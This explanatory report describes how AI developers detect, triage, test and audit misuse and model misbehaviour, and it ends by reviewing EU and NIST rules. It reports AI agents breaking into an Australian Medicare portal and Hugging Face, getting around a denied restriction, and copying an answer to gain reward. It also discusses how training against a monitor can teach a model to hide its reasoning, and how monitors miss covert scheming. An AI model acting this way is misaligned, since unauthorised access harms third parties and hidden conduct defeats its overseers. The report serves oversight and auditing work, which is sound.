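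The reduction is large, but it covers only the copying that Anthropic detects. Anthropic claims a false positive rate of less than 0.1%, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. On a large product, that rate could still mean many wrongly blocked requests.

### Surveillance of ordinary users

To link accounts, a company has to compare the behaviour of all its users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports that, after Anthropic's February announcement, a user on X remarked that the company seemed to be boasting of how easily it could identify its customers. The remark has some force, because Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts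 to individual researchers, and the same methods might identify a journalist or a dissident who uses Claude under another name.

The people whose questions Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on had even less say. They believed they were using a Chinese company's model and had no reason to read Anthropic's terms. Yet Anthropic saw enough of their conversations to describe one company's plans for its AI programme and a user's analysis of camera footage that tracked a particular person. Anthropic fairly presents this as a failing of the companies that forwarded the data, but the case also shows how much investigators can read once they suspect a network.

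A company can reduce the intrusion by linking accounts under code numbers and revealing a name or a conversation only when the combined evidence is strong. Deleting the links after a few weeks would also help, but the company might then never gather enough evidence to detect a campaign that sends one request a month from each account. A stateful monitor also has to keep some users' conversations to compare them with other people's later requests, and customers with zero retention have paid or applied to avoid having their conversations kept.

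The case for linking is strongest where misuse is harmful and hard to see in single requests, as with attacks on computer networks, and weaker for the copying of AI models. Anthropic argues that copied models endanger the public because they lose its safeguards. But copying also threatens its business, and customers may reasonably object to surveillance that mainly protects a company's sales.

### Campaigns that cross companies or adapt

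A company can only link requests that it receives. If the 40 requests in the first example were split equally among four developers, each would see ten. The combined ratio for ten requests is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so each developer would have odds of 58 in a million, while the odds from all 40 requests together would still be 11 to 1.

Some operators use several models at once. Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps in which other developers' models did the non-conversational work. It also reports that Zhipu collected answers from another American developer's leading model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Judged only by the requests sent to Claude, grading answers to security exercises could look like ordinary research.

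Anthropic shared its findings on the dating apps with the other developers, and it shares technical indicators of copying with developers and cloud providers. Such sharing can restore some of the missing evidence without anyone exchanging conversations. It also makes errors more harmful, because if one company wrongly links a person to a scam, that person could lose access to several products. The companies would need to record where each indicator came from, or two of them might treat the same mistaken report as independent confirmation.

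People who run campaigns also change their behaviour when a company acts against them. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of the release of a new Claude model, and resellers replace banned accounts with new ones. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still complete part of a task. But spreading the work more thinly requires more accounts, and each one needs a means of payment and an internet connection that may link it to the others.

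Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts and act against all of them together instead of banning them one by one. It has also made Claude summarise its reasoning before responding, which makes the answers less useful for training another model. Unlike a ban, this works against accounts that nobody has linked to a network.

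## Sorting flags for human review and acting on them

Judge models, clustering and account linking all produce flags, usually far more than people can read. Someone has to decide which flags to read, how soon, and what the company should do about those that prove to be real. This sorting is a form of triage, in which reviewers handle flags by urgency rather than order of arrival.

### Ten thousand flags, 500 readings a day

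A program first groups flags that are near copies of each other. If 3,000 flags come from variations of one spam message, a reviewer can read ten of them and record one verdict for the group. However, the verdict may not fit every flag. If a quarter of the group were something else, ten randomly chosen flags would still all be spam about one time in 18. Reviewers should therefore also read any flag in the group with an unusually high severity score.

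A judge model can supply that score, and a simple rule for ordering the flags is

priority = probability that the flag is real × harm if it is real

Suppose the company gives a fake review a harm of 1 and a death threat a harm of 1,000. A flag with a 90% probability of being a fake review gets a priority of 0.9, while one with a 5% probability of being a death threat gets 50. Sorting by probability alone would put the fake review first. The harm values are the company's judgements, and it makes sense to set them higher for ongoing activity, because a quick response can still prevent some of the damage.

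Now suppose 10,000 flags remain each day after grouping. Their precision is 8%, as in the earlier example of a rare misbehaviour, so 800 are real. Let 20 of those be severe. The team can read 500 flags a day, which at 15 minutes each is full-time work for about 16 people. The judge's severity scores are useful but imperfect:

| Judge's score | Flags | Real | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 450 | 90 | 15 |
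| Medium | 2,550 | 255 | 4 |
| Low | 7,000 | 455 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 20 |

The order of reading then makes a large difference.

| What the team reads | Real cases found per day | Severe cases found per day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 flags at random | 40 | 1 |
| The 450 highest scores and 50 of the rest at random | About 94 | About 15 |
| The 500 highest scores | About 95 | About 15 |

Under any of these plans the team never reads the other 9,500 flags, because the next day brings 10,000 more.

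With the random share, the team finds about one fewer real case a day but learns what its severity scores miss. It learns this slowly for severe cases, because five of the 9,550 lower-scoring flags are severe. After a month of reading 50 random flags a day, the team has only about a 54% chance of having seen one. The random share works much better for ordinary cases, since a month of reading would include about 110.

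The team should record how it chose each flag for review as well as the verdict. In the mixed plan, 19% of the flags that people read are real, and using this figure as the judge's precision would overestimate it more than twofold. Each of the 50 randomly chosen flags represents 191 flags. If four of the 50 are real, the corrected estimate is (90 + 4 × 191) ÷ 10,000, or 8.5%, which is close to the true figure. The record should also include the version of the rule, the passage that decided the verdict, and whether the flag came from an employee's own test. If two people read some of the flags independently, the team can see how much the verdicts depend on the reviewer.

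How quickly a person must review a flag depends on its severity. A flag for a fake review can wait a week, but one for an agent breaking into a network needs attention within minutes, at any hour. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case from September 2026 in which a model in training reached the live internet without permission. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the model was still training.

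OpenAI described the system behind such alerts in October. As NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains, each stage uses more computing power on fewer cases. Probes like those used in inline checks screen the activity with a sensitive setting that tolerates false alarms. A reviewing model reads the flagged agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that looks suspicious, an investigating agent goes through the available history, checks what the task was for and can run code to examine the evidence. Human responders get an alert if the case may need intervention. (Major training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.)

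OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Like the random sample of rejected responses suggested earlier for cascades, this sample lets the team estimate how many cases the first stage misses, as long as the reviewing model recognises them.

### OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents

The fullest public figures on such a review cover the coding agents OpenAI's staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports OpenAI's account from March 2026. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session, including the model's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end. It assigns a category and severity level and alerts staff to suspicious cases. The 30 minutes is the time to the alert, and OpenAI gives no figure for how long people then took to reach a verdict.

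The roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts mentioned earlier, including those from deliberate tests, came from tens of millions of sessions over five months. No real session triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues a hidden aim. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly in custom or local setups, was not monitored.

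A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, so people could read them all and the order hardly mattered. The risk lay in what the monitor scored too low or didn't flag. For a rough idea of its size, suppose there were 30 million sessions. If the monitor recognises every scheming session, the rule of three puts the upper bound at three sessions. If its recall is lower, the bound becomes

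3 ÷ recall

If the monitor's recall were 10%, up to 30 scheming sessions would be consistent with no alerts, and if it were zero, any number would be. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in open-ended real use. The 0.1% that the monitor doesn't cover could also amount to 30,000 sessions, and people with unusual setups may well give agents unusual work.

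So the absence of top-level alerts is good evidence that conspicuous scheming was very rare in these sessions, but weak evidence about scheming that is hard to recognise. The figures also all come from OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring as it existed in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Finds Gaps in OpenAI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

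The March figures on coding sessions don't apply to other uses of the same models, either. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into an Australian health statistics portal and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both break-ins happened during internal training and evaluation, which the figures did not cover.

The moderate alerts were still useful. In one case, an agent was denied access to something and tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI investigated and found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour. It revised the instructions, and IT Brief UK reports that similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

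### What evidence each response needs

Changing the instructions is one of several ways a company can respond to a confirmed finding. Responses that would do more harm if the finding were wrong need more evidence.

| Response | Evidence to have first | Harm if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | A plausible flag or a small rise in a rate | Some loss of privacy |
| Warn the user | A conversation that a person has read | An annoyed customer |
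| Suspend an account | Repeated confirmed misuse or one severe case, and a check for stolen credentials | An honest customer loses access |
| Change the instructions | A recurring fault that the team can reproduce with the old wording | New faults elsewhere |
| Roll back a release | A rise that appears with the new version and not the old one | Loss of the release's improvements |
| Add an inline check | A pattern visible in one conversation, and a measured false positive rate | Refusals for honest users |
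| Retrain the model | A fault that other fixes don't remove, and a likely cause in training | Wasted work and new faults |

For a single flag, a team can calculate how sure it needs to be. Acting does more good than harm on average if the probability that the flag is real is greater than

harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + benefit of acting rightly)

Suppose that suspending an honest customer does nine times as much harm as suspending a scammer prevents. The team then needs to be at least 90% sure before suspending anyone, so if a flag has 8% precision, a person has to read the conversation first. But if stopping a break-in prevents 50 times as much harm as pausing an agent for ten minutes causes, the threshold is about 2%, and a flag with 8% precision justifies an automatic pause before anyone reviews it.

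A team can also act before it knows the cause of a problem if the action is easy to reverse, as OpenAI did when it rolled back its sycophantic update. Knowing the cause matters most before retraining, because training on a wrong diagnosis may leave the fault in place and add others.

### Turning a finding into an inline check

The cluster of people asking for references from invented landlords made up 0.18% of a sample, which would be about 18,000 requests a day on a product with 10 million daily conversations. To block these requests, the team writes a definition based on conversations that reviewers have confirmed. It then collects similar but harmless conversations, such as real landlords describing real tenants, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. Before the classifier can block anything, the team runs it silently on live traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their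 weapons check, and people read a sample of what it would have blocked.

The team needs to check which users the false positives affect, because a low overall rate can conceal a high rate in one group. Suppose the classifier would wrongly stop 5,000 conversations a day, a false positive rate of only 0.05%. If all of them come from the 50,000 people a day who ask for help with honest letters about a tenancy, one in ten of those people gets a refusal. The team could make the check establish who the landlord is before it refuses, or pass doubtful cases to a slower judge.

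After the launch, the original judge model, with its instructions unchanged, should keep counting both the requests for fake references and the fake references the product supplies. If requests stay at 18,000 and supplied references fall to 2,000, the check is probably working. If both counts fall, people may have lost interest, or they may have changed how they ask so that neither the check nor the judge recognises the request.

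This procedure suits only findings that show up within one conversation, which the sixty comments about a mayoral candidate did not. It works best when the forbidden act is sharply defined, such as a connection to an address that isn't on an approved list. After OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found unauthorised access to outside websites, it added real-time alarms for when a model under test interacts with the internet without permission, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

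### Training the model against a monitored signal

A company may also want to use its flags in training, by lowering the model's score for every response that the judge flags. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving better, or by misbehaving in ways that the judge doesn't recognise. Training encourages both equally, because the score depends only on whether the judge flags the response.

Suppose an agent works around a restriction in 1,000 of every million sessions. In 900 of those sessions, it mentions the workaround in its written reasoning, and the judge flags all 900. After training, the number of flags falls to 90.

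| | Before training | After, if the conduct changed | After, if only the reasoning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Missed | 100 | 10 | 910 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

The trend chart shows the same 90% improvement in both cases. In the last column, though, nothing has improved, and the judge's recall has dropped from 90% to 9%. These are the extremes, and real training would probably produce a mixture. The team can find out how much of the improvement is real only by using a measure it didn't train on, such as the system's log of which files the agent opened. If it trains on the log too, the log becomes less informative. OpenAI avoids this problem with its measure of users' mood by not training on that measure.

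It is safer to use flags to find and remove the cause of a fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a case where this would apply. OpenAI found that, in one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program accessed the original, copied the answer and received full credit. A team could repair the tools and block access to the original program. Both changes remove the reward for the behaviour without making the judge's verdict part of the score, so the judge should remain as informative as before.

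### Detecting, understanding and notifying in the Medicare case

The agency Services Australia runs a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model got into non-public parts of the portal, ran commands and retrieved internal files, but did not access individual patients' records.

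Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and messages that the government later released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
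| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

The time to detect was therefore at most 54 days. No published account mentions an alarm in June. OpenAI found the breach because it began reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. Without that incident, the discovery might have come much later. The review covered billions of runs, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed which search or signal picked out this one. The Australian side had not noticed anything. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian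 inquiry*.

At least 29 more days passed before that email. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The public record doesn't show when it understood enough to report the breach, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was spent understanding it and how much was simply not reporting it. The extra time did not produce a complete account. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the public statement from later in September, quoted by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Either OpenAI's understanding changed after the email, or the two documents use the word differently. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information.

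Days also passed before the agency acted on the notification. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox. They began initial checks after the weekend. A phone call to the agency's security chief would probably have saved several days, and the agency could also have saved time by setting a shorter deadline for handling tips about possible break-ins.

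A later case shows that these intervals can change separately. On 29 September, OpenAI discovered that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public bushfire data in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state government after a 48-hour review. The News International credits the quick notice partly to the new real-time monitoring. OpenAI had become quicker to report what it found, but it took at least 91 days to discover the access.

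In the Hugging Face incident, an internal tool raised an alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement the next day, and it claimed responsibility publicly on 21 July (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI conceded that some earlier signals could have triggered a response sooner. Someone had to recognise the importance of those signals, so better detectors alone would not have been enough.

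Searching old records is expensive when nobody sorted them at the time. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, or about $45 million over three months. By early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations. It described most cases as low-severity, according to Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity*, though at least 53 involved an agent taking an image from ChatGPT users' activity and transferring it elsewhere. OpenAI expected checking each case to take months.

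On 10 November, Australia's government said it would require AI developers to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, rather than let companies decide when to give such notices, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that it is still unclear how long companies will have. Much will also depend on when the reporting period starts. If it started with an automatic flag of 8% precision, 92 of every 100 reports would be false. If it started only when a company believed it fully understood an incident, OpenAI's delay might have been within the rules. Starting it when staff first confirmed unauthorised access would avoid both problems, and in the Medicare case the period would have started by 12 August.

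## Testing the monitoring and letting outsiders check it

A reporting deadline applies only to incidents the company finds. If a monitor has flagged nothing for a month, either the misbehaviour is very rare or the monitor is missing it, and the chart looks the same either way. To find out which, a team can test the monitor on known misbehaviour or compare its findings with someone else's.

### Planted cases

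The most direct test is to add known misbehaviour to the traffic and count how much of it the monitor finds. Suppose a judge model reads every logged conversation, and one team writes 200 requests to write references from invented landlords, then sends them from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the reviewers.

| Stage | Planted cases that got this far |
|---|---|
| Sent to the product | 200 |
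| Stored in the log | 190 |
| Flagged by the judge | 152 |
| Read by a reviewer within a week | 38 |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 36 |

The judge flagged 152 of the 190 conversations it received, a recall of 80%, but the company confirmed only 36 of the full 200, or 18%. Part of the product doesn't log its conversations, and reviewers get to only a quarter of the flags. A test of the judge alone would have given the 80% figure and missed both of these faults.

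Small tests are weak evidence that a monitor has high recall. If the team plants ten severe cases and the monitor finds them all, it could still be catching as few as 74% of severe cases, because a monitor with that recall would pass the test one time in 20. Showing that recall is probably above 99% takes about 300 planted cases without a miss, by the rule of three. The team also has to keep a list of the planted cases and exclude them from its trend charts, because 200 planted cases would look like a 20% rise on a product with 1,000 real cases a day.

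If the people who wrote the judge's instructions also write the test cases, the results will look better than they should, because those people will plant the kinds of misbehaviour they have already thought of. It is better to have another team write the test cases in several languages and base them on confirmed real cases.

Misconduct by the model itself is harder to plant. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that a system may behave differently when it detects monitoring, so a team can't rely on provoking misconduct in a test. The team can instead add finished transcripts of misconduct to the judge's queue, which tests the judge without depending on the model to misbehave.

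Testing anomaly review requires keeping the subject of the test secret from the analysts. A team could plant 180 conversations about a made-up scheme and see whether the analysts report it. A single success or failure is weak evidence, so the team would have to repeat the test with different schemes.

### Blind labels and independent records

People can test the monitor on real traffic by labelling a mixture of flagged and unflagged conversations without knowing which were flagged. Someone who sees the flag will probably look harder for a fault, which makes the monitor seem more precise than it is.

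In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the judge caught 900 cases and missed 100, and a random check of unflagged conversations would probably have found none of those 100. Reading conversations that scored just below the judge's threshold works better. Suppose there are 20,000 of these, containing 60 of the missed cases. A blind reading of 2,000 should find about six, which implies about 60 in the whole group. The judge's recall is then at most about 900 ÷ (900 + 60), or 94%. The true figure is 90%, because the other 40 missed cases scored too low to be in that group.

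An automatic record can replace the human label for some behaviour, though no such record exists for something like flattery. Anthropic had a model classify Claude Code sessions and compared its labels with a log of whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes. That figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how many sessions with code changes the model put in some other category.

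### Replaying past incidents

A team can also run its current monitor on stored traffic from an old incident to see on which day the alarm would have sounded. It should settle the monitor's instructions and thresholds before the test, because someone who already knows that, for example, a Portuguese translation caused the incident can easily build an alarm for Portuguese.

The team also has to replay quiet periods to see how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose it raises an alarm on the third day of an incident that took the company 30 days to find, but also on 12 of 60 quiet days. At that rate, it would have had a 49% chance of raising an alarm within three days even if nothing had been wrong.

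Testing the monitoring by replaying past incidents requires the old conversations, so the company would have to save those from confirmed incidents before their usual deletion date, where its privacy terms allow this. It can replay only the incidents that someone eventually noticed.

### Estimating what nobody found

Users, journalists and outside researchers find incidents too. A team can compare those incidents with the ones its monitor found to estimate how many nobody has found. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from biology, where researchers mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

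Suppose users report 50 incidents in three months, the monitor finds 120, and 30 are on both lists. The monitor found 30 of the users' 50, or 60%. If it finds the same share of all incidents, its 120 are 60% of the total:

total = users' incidents × monitor's incidents ÷ incidents on both lists = 50 × 120 ÷ 30 = 200

| | Monitor found | Monitor missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reported | 30 | 20 | 50 |
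| Users did not report | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The two lists together contain 140 different incidents, so about 60 of the estimated 200 are on neither list. Chance alone gives that estimate a 95% range of roughly 160 to 235.

The calculation assumes that users are no more likely to report the incidents the monitor finds than the ones it misses. This is often untrue, because some incidents are obvious to everyone. The next table has the same two lists, but some incidents are much easier to notice than others.

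| Incidents | Total | Users reported | Monitor found | On both lists | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 40 | 70 | 28 | 18 |
| Subtle | 250 | 10 | 50 | 2 | 192 |
| All | 350 | 50 | 120 | 30 | 210 |

The formula again gives 200, but there are 350 incidents, and 210 of them are on neither list rather than the 60 the formula implies. If the team can sort its incidents into obvious and subtle ones, it can estimate each group separately. This gives the right answers, 40 × 70 ÷ 28 = 100 obvious incidents and 10 × 50 ÷ 2 = 250 subtle ones. However, the second estimate depends on just two shared incidents. It would have been 500 with one and 167 with three.

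The same problem affects OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged every interaction its employees had reported. The formula would imply that the monitor missed nothing, but employees and the monitor probably both catch obvious conduct most easily.

The estimate can also be too high. If users mostly report broken code while the monitor mostly looks for scams, the lists will share few incidents for that reason alone. If staff fail to match ten of the 30 shared incidents across the two lists, the estimate rises from 200 to 300.

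User reports also have biases. In Rao and colleagues' workshops, one participant said that people ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Another said that tracking of AI incidents depends heavily on news coverage. For misuse such as fake reviews, the users' list may be nearly empty, so the method may be of little use.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Auditors, regulators and large customers can't run most of these tests themselves, but they can ask the company for the results. Five figures cover most of what they need to know.

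| Figure | A useful answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic covered | The share of all conversations in each product, with a list of what is excluded | "Most of it", or a share of only the traffic the company may read |
| Smallest detectable rate | "We would probably find a behaviour that occurs once in 190,000 conversations within a week" | "We have found no cases" |
| Recall by severity | Recall at each level, with the number of test cases and who wrote them | One average for everything |
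| Time to detection | Days from the first occurrence to the first alarm, including the slowest cases | Minutes from the alarm to the response |
| Share of incidents first found outside the company | A count of who found each confirmed incident first | "None", from a company that outsiders can't easily contact |

The figure of one in 190,000 comes from the rule of three. A team that labels 100,000 conversations a day labels 700,000 in a week. If its judge has 80% recall, the team has at least a 95% chance of catching a behaviour at least once that week if the behaviour occurs in at least 3 ÷ (0.8 × 700,000) of conversations, or about 5.4 in a million. This also assumes that a person reads the flag and recognises it as real.

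A monitor can score well on average and still miss all the cases that matter most. If a test contains 990 mild cases and ten severe ones, and the monitor finds 970 of the mild cases and none of the severe ones, its overall recall is 97%.

Time to detection is easy to misread because incidents that nobody has found have no detection time. When OpenAI searched its old training runs, it found break-ins that were months old, so its average time to detection rose even though its monitoring had improved. A reviewer should therefore group incidents by the date they began.

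The share of faults found outside the company is probably the hardest figure for a company to improve by choosing its own tests. In the four regressions described earlier, users or testers noticed something before any automatic measure identified the fault. Those cases aren't representative of all incidents, because companies are more likely to publish explanations of faults the public already knows about. The share can also fall because fewer people report faults, and staff who are rewarded for lowering it may make reporting harder. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

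### Outside studies through Anthropic Insights

Even if a company answers all five questions well, outsiders still have to take its word for the answers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that gave outsiders somewhat more than the company's word. Three groups designed their own studies of Claude's traffic: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR. They worked through Anthropic Insights, the clustering tool formerly called Clio, so they received descriptions and counts for groups of conversations but never saw the conversations themselves.

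Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation in a sample. Stanford's researchers asked how people divide work with Claude, and found that in over half of conversations people handed over consequential tasks, such as work that is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. Oxford's researchers studied how users feel and how this relates to Claude's behaviour. METR asked how much time coding agents save and whether newer models save more. The Oxford and METR write-ups were unfinished when Anthropic published its account.

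The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic says it removed all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

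Anthropic itself drew a sample of about 250,000 conversations for each group from a fixed period in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford got conversations from the Claude.ai chatbot. METR's sample covered a period that included a model release and consisted of Claude Code conversations from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. All three samples left out customers on business plans and those who use Claude through other software.

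The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Its staff read every cluster before handing it over. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, covering between 3.0% and 4.3% of conversations, and told the researchers why. They later read the draft write-ups and asked for some corrections to the descriptions of the tool. The researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, and Anthropic released the same data to the public.

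The groups chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions, and that independence is valuable for research on how people use AI. They relied on Anthropic for everything in between. Anthropic chose the groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them, paid for the analysis, used its own model, Claude, to read the conversations, and made the final decision on what data to share. The groups could not check Claude's readings against the conversations.

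METR's earlier work shows why access to the text matters. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a judge model to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, based on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's own technical staff. METR could open a transcript or ask the colleague who had done the work. In the pilot it could do neither. METR did compare Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. This comparison is a useful check on Claude's time estimates, but it doesn't test how well Claude judges misconduct.

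The pilot is much less useful as a test of Anthropic's safety monitoring. None of the three groups set out to measure how much misuse the company misses. Their results revealed some misuse, and Anthropic shared most of it, withholding only the clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards. There is good reason not to publish those clusters, but a reviewer would learn the most from them about whether the safeguards work.

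The absence of a cluster is also weak evidence that a behaviour is rare. If a person had read all 250,000 conversations and found no case of the behaviour, the rule of three would put its prevalence below about 0.0012%. But the tool drops small clusters or merges them with others. If the minimum cluster size were 50 conversations, a behaviour that occurred in 40 of the 250,000, or 0.016%, could disappear from the results even if Claude had described every case correctly.

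To test the monitoring, an outside auditor would need other rights, such as the right to plant test cases and to read a random sample of conversations under a duty of confidentiality. Reading conversations would somewhat reduce users' privacy, which Anthropic's arrangement was designed to protect.

### What official texts require

European law requires some monitoring of AI systems after release, but the requirement is limited for most chatbots. *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because many people use it. Providers of high-risk systems must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the systems perform throughout their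 lifetime, and must be able to use that data to judge whether the systems still comply with the Act.

The start date of this duty is unclear. *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker, gives 2 August 2026 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the monitoring duty may formally apply, but providers have few requirements to monitor against. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly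 afterwards.

Companies may also be largely free to choose the form of their monitoring. According to the Council of the EU, one aim of the Commission's Omnibus proposal is to allow more flexibility by no longer prescribing a harmonised monitoring plan.

The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Omnibus did not postpone these duties. For the most capable models, they include tracking and reporting serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers can meet the duties, including by monitoring their models after release. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties also apply to developers who don't sign it.

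A new ban comes closer to requiring a company to look for misuse. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that it observes or others report. The explanatory part of the European Union's regulation lists abuse detection as one possible safeguard. An image-generator provider that never examined its traffic might therefore find it hard to show that its safeguards were adequate.

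The Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI. In cases it oversees directly, the Office can demand access to AI systems and explanations of them, inspect premises, copy records and appoint outside auditors. It can also order a company to keep data, which could matter a lot where conversations would otherwise be deleted after a month or two. An auditor might be able to use these powers to run the tests described above, but the powers don't set a minimum recall or a maximum time to detection for monitors.

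In the United States, NIST's 2026 report on monitoring deployed systems imposes no requirements. Rao and colleagues collected problems from three workshops and 87 papers. One participant complained that there were no standards for judging monitoring, and another said that people in practice ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. A third asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance checks when there are so many failures. NIST's March 2026 announcement, *New Report*, still lists how monitoring relates to auditing as an open question.

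NIST is also planning work on how to respond to AI incidents. *AI incident response*, a set of NIST slides, proposes two workstreams, the first of which would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems. Its examples of incidents include a state using several accounts to organise hacking and a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.
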